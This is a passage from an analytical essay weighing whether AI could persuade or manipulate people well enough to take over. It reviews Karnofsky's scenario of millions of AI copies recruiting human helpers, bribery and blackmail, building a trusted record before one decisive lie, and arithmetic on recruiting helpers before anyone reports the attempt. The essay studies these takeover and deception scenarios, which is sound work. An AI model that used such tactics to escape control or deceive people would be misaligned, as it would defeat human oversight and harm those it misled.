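That evidence is weaker than it sounds. Leaders can hire clever people, so they don't need to be the cleverest themselves. Intelligence tests also don't measure much of what leadership requires. Lyndon Johnson dominated the Senate through his talent for handling senators, and an AI might be far better than humans at that as well as at IQ test puzzles.

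Barak and Edelman also don't accept that the gap between humans and animals shows what would happen between AI and humans. With enough time and paper, a person can carry out any calculation, which no other animal can do. They treat this ability as a threshold that a species crosses once, after which a better machine adds only more resources. But those resources can matter, because a person could in principle work through a chess program by hand but would run out of time long before the first move.

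Adam Elkus doubts masterminds for a less mathematical reason, that they have to work through other people. In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), he borrows the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term "friction" for all the ways the world resists a plan. Vladimir Putin, for example, planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine largely alone. But he depended on informants, spies and officers who each told their superiors what they wanted to hear, so he badly misjudged whether Ukrainians would fight. Elkus adds that people are good at cheating machines. Uber and Lyft drivers, for instance, together tricked the companies' software into raising fares.

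An AI that needed human helpers would meet some of this friction, because they would lie to it, misunderstand it and try to make money out of it. But Cortés also depended on allies with their own aims, and he still took the Aztec capital. The people trying to stop an AI would have unreliable colleagues too. Elkus says that his objections don't decisively refute the takeover stories. They work better as a warning against plans that rely on every human doing as expected.

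### What evolution could afford

The evolutionary argument applies more to persuasion and deception than to planning. In 1976 the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey suggested that primates became intelligent mainly to deal with one another, and Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten later popularised the idea as "Machiavellian intelligence". Animals that outwit their companions leave more offspring, and those offspring are harder to outwit, which favours better tricks in the next generation. A sceptic can argue that, after a very long time, this process should have led humans to most of the tricks that work.

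The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. Byrne and Nadia Corp found in 2004 that primates deceive each other more often in species with a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain. But in 2017, Alex DeCasien and colleagues found that diet predicted primate brain size better than group size did.

Even if the hypothesis is right, a long contest need not have brought humans near the ceiling. Our ancestors only had to manipulate other humans a little better than their rivals did. If liars and listeners improve at the same rate, lies succeed about as often as before, so the success rate doesn't show how close either side is to the ceiling.

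Evolution also stops improving a trait when the drawbacks of further improvement outweigh the benefits. The brain is about 2 percent of an adult's weight and uses about 20 percent of the body's energy at rest. A slightly better manipulator who needed an extra meal a day might have left fewer children when food was scarce. So selection would have settled at the level of skill that a hunter-gatherer could find enough food to support, which may be well below the best possible. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and a large data centre can use more than a million times as much power.

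Hundreds of millions of years of selection for good eyesight brought one part of the human eye to a physical limit and left an obvious flaw in another. Some cells in the retina can respond to a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light. Yet the retina also has a blind spot where the optic nerve passes through it. The octopus eye, which evolved separately, has no blind spot. Without knowing how persuasion works in the brain, nobody can say whether human skill at it is near a limit, like the sensitivity of those cells, or has an avoidable flaw, like the blind spot.

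The AI Futures Project argues that life on the African savanna put no particular pressure on humans to forecast as well as possible. That argument is good for forecasting but much weaker for persuasion, since our ancestors did have to talk each other into things. But they mostly talked face to face with people they knew, so evolution had no chance to prepare anyone to write to a million strangers or to remember every word a listener had said in five years.

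Sceptics can make a better case on the grounds that listeners are hard to manipulate. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than is commonly thought. If speakers could regularly exploit listeners, people who ignored everything they heard would have done better, and human communication would have died out. It survived because listeners compare a claim with what they already believe, judge the reasons for it, and ask whether the speaker is competent and shares their interests. Mercier calls this checking "open vigilance".

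He also thinks it fails in a safe direction. Someone too tired or confused to weigh a message properly tends to fall back on what they already believed. If so, a persuader who overwhelms people with clever arguments may only make them more stubborn.

Huge numbers of people believe false and harmful things, which is an obvious objection to this view. Mercier answers that many of these beliefs have little effect on what people do. In 2016 a rumour spread that a pizzeria in Washington was hiding abused children. One man turned up with a rifle to free them. Most of the others who said they believed the rumour did nothing like that, and some left the restaurant a one-star review. Getting people to say they believe something is much easier than getting them to make a sacrifice for it, which fits what Narayanan and Kapoor say about self-interest.

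However, vigilance depends partly on a speaker's record, and an AI could build a very good one. Suppose it gives a finance director accurate advice every day for three years, then lies to her about a transfer. Its record would give her an excellent reason to believe the lie, though she could still catch it if it sounded implausible or if she phoned the bank. Human vigilance evolved for dealing with other humans, who seldom stay honest for years just to set up a single lie.

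### Ten words and half the pieces

Even a persuader of unlimited skill can use only the means of influence it has. Caplan's claim that no ten words could make him kill himself rests on this idea, as does the comparison with a superhuman chess program that starts without half its pieces.

Chess gives a rough measure of how much skill can make up for a shortage of pieces. According to Astral Codex Ten, when computers first beat the world champion in 1997, a handicap of one pawn was enough to give humans the advantage again. The handicap needed is now about 2.4 pawns. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine pawns, each side starts with the equivalent of 39 pawns. So roughly three decades of progress beyond the best human is worth about 6 percent of the starting pieces, and losing half the pieces is a disadvantage about eight times as large. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, got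 an estimate from an AI model that perfect play would be worth only three to five pawns, though he couldn't follow the model's reasoning.

The missing pieces are harder to identify in a conversation. A chatbot that talks to a stranger once, for five minutes, has very few pieces. One that has read the person's email, controls their calendar and can send money has many more, even if it is no cleverer. The comparison is therefore a good argument for restricting an AI's access, but it doesn't show that an AI with ordinary access would be weak.

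The ten-word limit in Caplan's example matters less than it seems. "Your house is on fire, take the back stairs now" is ten words long, and it would get almost anyone out of bed and down the stairs at three in the morning, because they already want to live. No ten words would get the same person to go back to sleep in a house they could see burning. Caplan is safe mostly because he strongly wants to stay alive, and he would probably be just as safe if the limit were a thousand words.

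That helps the sceptics more where people have strong, settled wishes than where an AI only needs to change what someone believes about the situation. A false fire warning works, at least until the listener reaches the stairs and smells no smoke. Similarly, someone who would never knowingly help an AI escape might still do so by installing a software update they believe is routine.

In a longer conversation, the AI can say more and learn from the person's replies what is working. At 250 words a minute, a person can read 15,000 words in an hour. In principle, the AI could identify a person's type from a small number of replies. Twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a million types if each question splits the remaining types in half and the person answers honestly. But knowing someone's type is useful only if the AI could say something that would influence that type of person, and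 there may be nothing that would influence someone who has firmly decided not to do something.

The extra time also helps the listener, who can look things up, sleep on the decision or ask someone else. Unlike the gatekeeper in the AI-Box Experiment, the listener can also end the conversation at any time, though this is harder for an employee who has to work with the AI every day.

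## The view that a modest advantage is enough

A third group of writers thinks an AI could be dangerous even if the sceptics are right that none will ever be much better with people than a good human salesman. A company might be able to run 300 million copies of such an AI, far more than the number of good salesmen anyone could hire. The company could also give every office worker a copy to consult for years, and the copies could pay people when talking to them didn't work.

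### A very large number of ordinary minds

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, based the argument on how many copies of an AI could run at once in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He imagines an AI that can do anything a person working remotely can do, but no better. Creating such a system takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky assumes 10^30 calculations to train it and 10^14 a second to run it. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. If training took a year, the same computers could run about 300 million copies at once.

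That is about 6 percent of the world's working-age population, and more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves. Both of his inputs are guesses, but if each copy cost ten times as much to run, there would still be 30 million of them. The copies could also earn money and rent more computers.

Karnofsky compares AIs to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who want to bring down civilisation and can reach Earth only through the internet. The AIs' first problem would be that humans can switch off the computers they run on. So they would recruit people to rent servers and buy property, using money, lies or threats, or by sincerely telling them that AIs will probably end up in charge and will treat their helpers better. The authorities would find it hard to notice anything, because the property would officially belong to a human. None of this requires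 unusual charm, since criminals already find people who will lend out their bank accounts for a fee.

Karnofsky assumes that the copies all want to defeat humanity and will work together, and he leaves the reasons for another time. A plot with 300 million members would be hard to keep secret. If each copy had a 1 in 100 million chance of giving it away, there would be about a 95 percent chance that at least one did. Karnofsky expects that people would catch some AIs stealing or lying, but he doubts that the world would stop using AI over it. He compares the situation to a revolution, in which most people avoid hopeless attacks on the government but join quickly once they see a chance of winning.

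### Advisers, bribes and ambitious friends

Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, focuses more on how much time an AI could spend with each person. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), she accepts the evolutionary argument that a stranger shouldn't be able to talk people into important things quickly. Only about 5 percent of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017, and the CIA's mind-control programme, MKUltra, achieved little. But friends and spouses probably influence people much more than strangers do, and no political campaign can give every voter such a close relationship. Barnes thinks persuasion is limited mostly by a shortage of personal attention, which AI could provide in any quantity.

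One of her examples is an assistant that gives correct answers whenever its user can check them. The user comes to trust it on questions they can't check, and starts reading its summaries of the news. Another is a companion that influences its user's opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. She gave each a 30 percent chance of becoming possible at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans, and called these estimates "very made-up numbers".

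Neither system would have to change anyone's mind permanently. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that most of the effect of one conversation wears off within months, but an adviser only has to get its user to return before then. An adviser that talked to the same person every day would also learn which of its arguments had lasted. The developer needn't intend any of this, because an assistant trained on customers' ratings tends to learn to tell people what they like to hear.

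Barnes thought this threat was perhaps a tenth as large as the standard one, in which an AI seeks power for itself. A commenter replied that her threshold for danger was too high. The commenter supposed that each weekly hour of slanted media moves a person 2 percentile points towards one side in politics. If AI just doubled that effect and let one censor do the work of a hundred, the commenter would consider the world "really dangerous". That danger, though, would come from the governments and movements that own the tools, even if the AI had no aims of its own.

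The LessWrong post *my brush with superhuman persuasion* concludes that bribery and blackmail work better than argument, because the target only has to believe in the payment or the threat and doesn't have to think the request is a good idea. Bribery takes little skill, but the target has to trust the AI to pay, since nobody can sue an AI for breaking its word. The AI could get round this by paying in advance. Many helpers wouldn't need a bribe, such as a courier who earns the usual rate for collecting a parcel and has no reason to ask who placed the order.

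*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that an AI could take over a country through human politicians. It would back several ambitious people, give more help to those who made progress, and wait for a crisis. Lenin, for example, failed for years before a war gave him his opportunity. Backing many people partly answers the objection that famous leaders were just lucky. If one agitator in 10,000 succeeds by luck, an AI on good terms with all 10,000 doesn't need to predict which one.

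A reader of the post imagined a more modest scenario, in which a likeable AI introduces a few talented people to each other and they cooperate because they all trust it. The reader admitted that the most useful recruits, such as young engineers and security experts, seem unusually unlikely to get attached to chatbots.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

How much an AI gains from being able to try again depends on how far a failure sets it back. The percentages in this example are invented.

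Suppose an AI has a 1 percent chance of success each time it approaches a person. The chance that 300 independent approaches all fail is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so the AI has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once, even though it is a terrible persuader by ordinary standards. Scam emails work roughly like this, because one victim is enough to make a profit and most people who see through the email just delete it. An AI looking for someone to rent a server for it would be in a similar position.

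Now suppose that 5 percent of the people who refuse also report the approach, and that the first report ends the campaign. Each approach succeeds 1 percent of the time and leads to a report 4.95 percent of the time. Otherwise the AI moves on to the next person. Its chance of succeeding before anyone reports it is 1 divided by 5.95, or about 17 percent. A longer list of names would hardly help, because the average campaign ends after about 17 approaches. Someone trying to recruit a spy inside a company with a good security team has this problem.

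If ten people must all agree, and each does so half the time, the chance of success is about one in a thousand. Unanimous juries require everyone to agree, and so do dangerous actions that need several people's approval. If only six of the ten have to agree, as on a committee that decides by majority, the chance is 38 percent.

The table shows what a slightly better persuader would gain in each situation.

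| What the AI needs | Chance with each person | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| One yes from 300 people, with no reports | 1% → 2% | 95% → 99.8% |
| One yes before the first report | 1% → 2% | 17% → 29% |
| Ten yeses from ten people | 50% → 60% | 0.1% → 0.6% |
| At least six yeses from ten people | 50% → 60% | 38% → 63% |

A modest advantage matters most on the committee, where it turns a probable defeat into a probable win, and it has a similar effect in close elections. The scammer hardly needs an advantage. When everyone must agree, a modest advantage isn't nearly enough, because the AI would have to win over each person about 93 percent of the time to have an even chance.

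These calculations treat each person's answer as independent of the others. If everyone has seen the same warning on the news, 300 attempts may be little more likely to succeed than one.

The AI can reduce the risk from reports by acting quickly. If it contacts all 300 people in the same minute, its chance of getting a yes goes back up to 95 percent, though it should also expect about 15 reports. That may be enough if it wants a password it can use immediately. It is much less useful if the helper has to spend months setting up a secret data centre, as in Karnofsky's story, because investigators would have that time to follow up the reports.

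### Rival persuaders

If everybody has a persuasive AI, their effects may cancel out. One reader of the LessWrong post expected that many more people would then compete for power, and that it would be more evenly spread as a result.

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports a test with 83 people. Among those whose chatbots always disagreed with them, 59 percent changed their opinion, compared with 31 percent of those who got a balanced set of chatbots. About a third also changed their opinion when the chatbots agreed with them, so the balanced set may have had no persuasive effect. This would be consistent with opposing chatbots cancelling out each other's influence, but with fewer than 30 people in each group, the result could easily be chance.

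Even if rival users cancel out each other's advantage, the company that supplies their AI may still have one. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when both sides of a contest use the best AI, its developer can tilt the result by deciding which positions the AI will argue for. Giving every customer equal access wouldn't prevent this.

Persuaders also offset each other only when they want opposite things from the same person, as two election campaigns do. Two swindlers after the same pensioner's savings want the same thing, so they don't. Someone who discusses politics with only one assistant never hears from competing ones.

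Karnofsky adds that a balance of power between companies or governments does not protect humans if the AIs side with each other. That is true, but his argument again assumes that they would do so. AIs with different goals could have good reasons to report each other. If rival AIs raised the reporting rate in the example from 5 percent to 50 percent, the chance of recruiting someone before the first report would fall from 17 percent to 2 percent.

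### Getting an audience

A persuader also has to get people to listen. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered people a dollar to talk to it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, 73 (less than 1 percent) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, if the chatbot won over 5 percent of the people it talked to, showing the ad to 130 million American adults would gain about 57,000 votes.

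Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, depending on how it finds people to talk to, compared with $100 for ordinary video ads. But their assumptions favour the chatbot. They assumed that it would keep all of its experimental effect in real life, while the ads would keep only 1 percent, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. With the experts' median estimate of 14 percent, the ads would cost about $7 per voter. A more persuasive chatbot would cost less per persuaded voter, but it still couldn't persuade people who never clicked on the ad to talk to it.

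Hackenburg and colleagues also expect that difficulty reaching people will limit AI persuasion. Platforms already check who their users are and will probably check more carefully as AI improves. Messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so reach can matter more than skill in influencing the public.

Barnes's assistant doesn't have this problem, because its users open it themselves. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes the head of an AI company as an especially valuable target because whoever controls the company's models can reach its users, and can also hide spyware in the code those models write for other businesses. Limited access is therefore a weak objection when people already use the AI every day, though it is a good one when an unknown AI has to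 find its own audience.

Warnings can make a familiar chatbot less persuasive. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers gave participants a card about the chatbot they were going to talk to, and some cards included a warning that it intended to persuade them. The researchers estimated that this warning made the chatbot less persuasive on all 60 policy issues. Everyone had to chat for at least two rounds, so the experiment can't show whether the warning would have put people off starting. Chen and colleagues found that their chatbot was about equally persuasive whether it claimed to be human or admitted to being an AI. People seem to mind a persuader's motives more than its being a machine, but a developer can warn them only about motives it has discovered.

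### Deals instead of takeovers

An AI that could defeat humanity might still prefer not to fight. Powerful parties with conflicting aims often trade with each other or keep out of each other's way. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves walk among their young. The wolves find it easier to catch rodents near the monkeys, so they leave the young alone. Rival companies, and even rival drug gangs, usually do better by looking for new customers than by trying to destroy each other. Greater power would make war easier for an AI, but it would also make it easier to avoid conflict or to buy all the servers and labour it wants, which would give it less reason to seize them.

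However, these examples come from relationships that lasted, so they leave out species that a stronger neighbour wiped out. Humans have destroyed many rainforest species by clearing land, without any hostility towards them. A deal may also last only as long as each side needs the other or can hurt it. The city-state of Tlaxcala received privileges for helping Cortés against the Aztecs, but it still came under Spanish rule.

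One reader of the LessWrong post asked what a very persuasive AI could do with its power at first, while it still needed humans to run power stations and build computers. Another replied that it would convince everyone that AI was now safe, speed up the introduction of robots that could replace human workers, and then take over. The second reader admitted that everything before the takeover would probably happen much the same way if AI really were safe.

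## What comparisons with children, apes and clever people show

People who expect AI to become far more socially skilled than humans have no example to show, so they often point to existing gaps. Adults out-plan small children, and humans decide which forests chimpanzees get to keep. They argue that if an AI were as far above us as we are above children and chimpanzees, we would have as little chance of resisting it. This argument works only if adults prevail over children, and humans over chimpanzees, because they are cleverer, and if an AI would have the same sort of advantage over people.

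### Apes and toddlers at the same tests

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half on the same set of tests. Some tests were physical, such as tracking a hidden reward as it changed places or using a stick to reach one. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution the experimenter had just shown. If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have done better on both kinds.

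| Correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tests | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tests | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Seeing what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |

The children beat the orangutans on both kinds of test, but they beat the chimpanzees overall only on the social ones. Leaving out learning by demonstration shrinks that lead from 38 points to about 20. People don't outwit rivals by copying demonstrations, and none of the tests required deceiving or outmanoeuvring anyone. Humans designed and ran the tests, though Herrmann and colleagues found no sign that this put the apes at a disadvantage.

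Later research suggests that chimpanzees are better at understanding other minds than earlier work indicated. According to *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, chimpanzees look towards the place where someone wrongly believes an object is hidden, even though the chimpanzees know it has gone. But *Understanding others' preferences* reports that evidence of apes deliberately reasoning about beliefs and desires is sparse.

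Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans evolved specialised social skills for learning from each other. Dogs fit this view, since they do worse than chimpanzees on physical tests but better on social ones. If social skill is a separate ability, a machine could be brilliant at physics and still be bad with people. That weakens Alexander's argument that a mind far beyond ours would be good at manipulation, but it doesn't show that an AI would be socially clumsy. Today's chatbots learned from an enormous amount of human conversation, which is relevant practice for dealing with people.

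One reading of the results also supports Alexander. The children did better than the apes at some physical tests that involved a hidden cause, such as using noise to work out which cup held a reward. Herrmann and colleagues admit that the special human ability may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. If so, an AI that was very good at finding hidden causes in physics might also be good at finding them in people.

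Chimpanzees can even do better than humans in a simple game of strategy. In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (Martin, Bhui and colleagues, 2014), pairs of chimpanzees played against each other on touch screens, each pressing Left or Right. The "Matcher" won food if both pressed the same side, and the "Mismatcher" won if they pressed different sides.

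Suppose a match on Left pays the Matcher three pieces of apple, a match on Right pays one, and any mismatch pays the Mismatcher two. The Mismatcher should press Right three times out of four, in no particular pattern. Pressing Left then earns the Matcher an average of 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 pieces a turn, and pressing Right earns 1 × 3/4 = 0.75, so the Matcher can't gain by favouring either side. The Matcher should press each side half the time, because a mismatch pays the Mismatcher the same whichever side they press. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium because neither player could do better by changing only their own choices.

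In three versions of the game, Mismatchers at equilibrium would press Right 50, 75 and 80 percent of the time. The chimpanzees pressed it 50, 73 and 79 percent of the time. Humans played only the third version, and their choices were on average about 13 percentage points from the equilibrium, compared with 2 points for the chimpanzees.

The comparison isn't quite fair. The chimpanzees played many more rounds than the humans, who played 400, but they were still closer to the equilibrium over their first 400 rounds. Each chimpanzee also played against its mother or offspring, while the humans played against strangers. Martin and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees compete more in daily life, and that humans may have lost some skill at tracking an opponent's moves as their brains specialised in language. The humans weren't allowed to talk during the game.

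None of this means that a chimpanzee would beat a human at planning a coup, because the game limits how much intelligence can help. In a game like this, a cleverer player can gain only from the other player's mistakes. Against a chimpanzee that pressed Right unpredictably three times out of four, an AI playing Matcher would average 0.75 pieces of apple a turn, however intelligent it was. If a person pressed Right only 62 percent of the time, the AI could press Left every time and average 3 × 0.38 = 1.14 pieces.

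### Why humans rule over chimpanzees

The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* objects that humans and chimpanzees are only one example of a cleverer species controlling a less clever one. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, yet leopards kill them, and chimpanzees don't control the forest. The author doesn't know of any general pattern in which the cleverest animal in a place controls it. Something seems to separate humans from all other animals, and the author thinks it is an open question whether anything similar will separate AI from humans.

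Several readers thought the difference was accumulated knowledge. One cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, which describes European explorers dying in places where local people lived comfortably. The explorers had the same kind of brain as the locals, but nobody had taught them what to eat. Henrich also describes small, isolated groups that forgot how to make complex things such as boats. Another reader quoted the writer David Chapman, who says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. That is probably too strong, since early humans already depended on cooking and other skills they had to learn from each other. Still, the readers' point applies to Cortés, who relied on ships and steel that other people had invented.

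If this is right, human dominance over chimpanzees doesn't come from one human's ability to out-think one chimpanzee. A person alone in a forest with no tools or training might have no advantage over a chimpanzee.

An AI would share some of the human advantage, since it can read far more than any person can in a lifetime. But nearly everything it reads comes from people. One reader doubted that a language model would have amounted to much in 1950, even with modern computers, because there was no internet to train it on. The post suggests that the big step was going from hardly accumulating knowledge to doing it at all, and that doing it better may matter less.

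The replies are mostly about speed. A human expert takes 20 or 30 years to train, while an AI can copy itself in minutes. A world full of fast AIs might feel like the situation one reader imagined, being awake for only one day a month while everybody else carried on as usual. The reader expected to be completely lost after a few of those days.

People facing an AI have a big advantage over chimpanzees facing humans, though, because people can read what the AI writes. If an AI used a new confidence trick on a million people, some of the victims would describe it, and a newspaper could explain it to everyone else. Chimpanzees never warn each other about tranquilliser darts in this way. People would lose this protection if AIs developed new tricks faster than anyone could describe them, or if the victims never noticed.

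Accumulated knowledge therefore most strongly supports Karnofsky's argument about huge numbers of AIs working together, and is much weaker evidence about whether one AI could talk one person into something.

### Catching a child in a lie

In 2017 the psychologists Jennifer Gongola, Nicholas Scurich and Jodi Quas combined the results of 45 experiments in which 7,893 adults judged whether 1,858 children, aged 3 to 15, were telling the truth. Palo Alto University's *(In)Accuracy of Adults' Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance* reports that the adults were right 54 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 50. They believed 64 percent of the true statements and caught 47.5 percent of the lies. Adults are about as accurate when they judge other adults.

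Suppose a quarter of what a child says is untrue. At those rates, about 30 percent of the statements an adult calls lies would be lies, compared with 25 percent if the adult guessed at random.

Police officers, social workers and teachers did only slightly better than other people. The children's age made little difference overall, although in the five experiments that compared three age groups, adults judged the youngest children more accurately than the oldest. So adults' much greater intelligence and experience barely helped them judge the children.

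However, the adults had very little information to judge from. Many of the interviews consisted of yes-or-no questions and lasted only seconds. In *Adults Usually Can't Catch Kids in a Lie*, Gongola told Live Science that most of the adults didn't know the children, and that parents or teachers might do better with children they did know. Parents can also check some of what a child tells them, for example by feeling whether the toothbrush is wet when she says she has brushed her teeth.

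It's hard to say whether much better scores are possible, as they were in human chess, or whether the low scores are near the limit, as in calling a coin toss. Research on children's lies suggests that young children often give themselves away, so there are probably signs to notice. But one child may look at the floor when she lies and another when he is shy, so that sign wouldn't help a stranger with ten seconds to decide. If a computer program could catch 80 percent of the lies in the same recordings without flagging many true statements, that would prove there was room for improvement.

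The experiments also show that a speaker can fool a much cleverer listener. Children got away with about half their lies because they knew what had happened and the adults didn't. People could sometimes deceive an AI for the same reason.

Adults control children, but often by means other than outwitting them. A mother who wants her son to go to bed can carry him there, turn off the television or cancel tomorrow's ice cream. She also knows his habits, and he has no money. A brilliant babysitter may do worse on her first evening than a parent of average intelligence, because the boy knows she can't cancel the ice cream.

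Intelligence matters more when a mother asks her young son whether he wants the red pyjamas or the blue ones, so that he thinks about pyjamas and forgets to argue about going to bed. It is easy to imagine an AI having better tricks for adults, but this one works partly because the mother decides what the choices are.

Parents can keep a child believing in Father Christmas for years. The lie isn't very clever, but the parents buy the presents and almost every other adult supports the story. Children often learn the truth from another child.

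An AI that summarized all of someone's news and email would be in a position like the parents', while a chatbot talking to a stranger is more like the babysitter. Because so much of the parents' power comes from what they control, the comparison with children is a rather poor way to estimate how persuasive an AI would be.

### The genius and the cat

Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, has made the opposite point. In a 2016 talk, he imagined the physicist Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Even if Hawking spent his whole career studying cats, he couldn't persuade an unwilling cat to go in.

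The example works because Hawking was almost completely paralysed. Anyone with a towel and thick gloves can usually get a cat into a carrier, though Cegłowski would answer that this is brute force and has nothing to do with intelligence. A patient owner can also use some understanding of cats, by leaving the carrier open for a week with tuna inside and closing the door once the cat is used to eating there. That still takes hands, which an AI that can only talk lacks.

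In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines humans whose purpose is to serve ants. His subject is how people could give sensible instructions to a superintelligence, not persuasion, but his stories also help in thinking about persuasion. In one, the humans may only give the ants information. They can tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infectious disease, so a fungus destroys the colonies. In another, the humans may also act in ways the ants would recognise. They turn infected ants away from the nest, and the ants have no idea why.

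A person can turn an ant around without its agreement. People also control ants by leaving out sweetened poison. The workers want it and carry it home, where it kills the colony.

An AI can use words to influence people far more than it could influence ants or cats, because people can understand claims about things they can't see. A person can fear a fire they have only been told about, or pay a fine to avoid a court case that doesn't exist. The ability to follow an argument makes people easier to deceive in some ways, but it also lets them ask questions and check the answers.

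A creature that can't follow an argument is also immune to threats. A reader of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* brought up the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who plainly can't swerve will beat a rational opponent, however clever the opponent is. In much the same way, people give way to a goat on a narrow road because it doesn't understand what a car could do to it, so there is no point in threatening it. Force still works, since a driver who is really in a hurry can get out and push the goat. A guard who never reads an AI's messages has some of the same protection, which is presumably why Yudkowsky's rules for the AI-Box Experiment made the gatekeeper keep talking.

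Conitzer also considers whether AI might end up only slightly cleverer than humans because human minds are already close to a peak. He finds this implausible, given how recently humans appeared. He takes more seriously the idea that language and culture could let people understand almost anything eventually, though he doubts that anyone can be confident of it. If the idea is right, people will never be quite as lost as the ants, but they could still lose a great deal before they caught up. For example, someone can lose their savings in an afternoon to an investment fraud that they would have seen through after a week of study.

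### Can a leader be too clever?

Comparisons between people avoid some of these problems, because everyone can talk. In 1985 the psychologist Dean Simonton argued that a leader can be too intelligent for a group. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017) explain and test his theory in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*

Simonton started with a simple model in which leaders can influence anyone less intelligent than they are. On a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 16, someone with an IQ of 116 scores higher than 84 percent of people, and someone with an IQ of 132 scores higher than 98 percent. More intelligence never reduces a leader's influence in this model, but above 132 it adds little because so few people score higher.

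He then made two changes. He assumed that people can follow only someone up to about 16 points above them, and he counted everyone more intelligent than the leader as a possible critic. Subtracting the critics from the people who can follow gives a rough measure of the leader's influence.

| Leader's IQ | Can follow the leader | Possible critics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 50% | −16 points |
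| 108 | 38% | 31% | 7 points |
| 119 | 31% | 12% | 19 points |
| 132 | 14% | 2% | 11 points |
| 148 | 2% | 0.1% | 2 points |

The difference is largest at an IQ of about 119. The best IQ for a leader is about 1.2 standard deviations above the group's average, so it is higher in a group with a higher average.

To test this, Antonakis and colleagues collected ratings of 379 middle managers from people who worked with them, and IQ scores for 171 of the managers. They expected the ratings to peak at an IQ of about 124. The peak came at about 120, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Above that, more intelligent managers tended to get lower ratings for qualities such as inspiring people and planning. But the scores roughly followed a bell curve, which implies that only about 10 of the 171 managers scored above 128, so the evidence for a decline at the very top comes from very few people.

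Ratings of leaders also don't measure how well their groups perform, and Scientific American notes that groups with smarter leaders do better by objective measures. Antonakis and colleagues point out that the brightest American presidents tended to win office by the narrowest margins, but that estimates of presidents' intelligence have a correlation of 0.55 with historians' ratings of their performance, which is high for this kind of research. They also cite evidence that people in the top 1 percent for intelligence are unusually common among the chief executives of America's largest companies. This counts against defending Barak and Edelman's essay on the grounds that very intelligent people don't seem to have an advantage in such jobs, although clever people may also get them because they went to famous universities.

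Intelligence still seems to explain little of how people see their leaders. An earlier review of many studies found a correlation of only 0.17 between leaders' intelligence and outcomes such as how effective others thought they were, which means intelligence accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in those outcomes. A much larger gap in intelligence might matter more, but this finding doesn't support the idea that influence rises in step with intelligence.

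Simonton's formula can't be literally right for a superintelligence that can write stories for young children. It would give such a machine no influence, because nobody would be within 16 IQ points of it. Simonton assumed that leaders don't simplify what they say, because simplifying might seem condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others. He recognised that if leaders could simplify successfully, his first model would apply instead, and extra intelligence would never reduce their influence.

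Matching an explanation to the listener should be easier for an AI than for a manager. A manager giving a speech has to choose one level for the whole room, but a chatbot can explain the same plan separately to the finance director and the night porter, in a different way for each. It might still seem aloof, or annoy the porter by talking down to him. This is only a guess based on the theory, since Antonakis and colleagues studied managers, not machines.

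Some plans are still hard to understand when explained in simple words, though. Suppose an AI tells a mayor to close a bridge that looks sound. If the reason is rust inside a cable, the AI can explain that in one sentence and an engineer can check the cable. If the reason is a faint pattern in four thousand sensor readings, the mayor has to trust the AI or keep the bridge open.

That difficulty affects an honest AI more than a dishonest one. An AI that wanted the bridge closed for its own reasons could just lie and say the cable was rusty. The mayor would understand the claim, and she could avoid being fooled only by sending the engineer to check.

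## How far people and events can be predicted

Nobody can check a forecast until the date it refers to, but scoring it is then easy. This makes forecasting the best test of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that trained humans are already near the limit.

### What a perfect forecaster would score

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who says 50 percent scores 0.25 either way.

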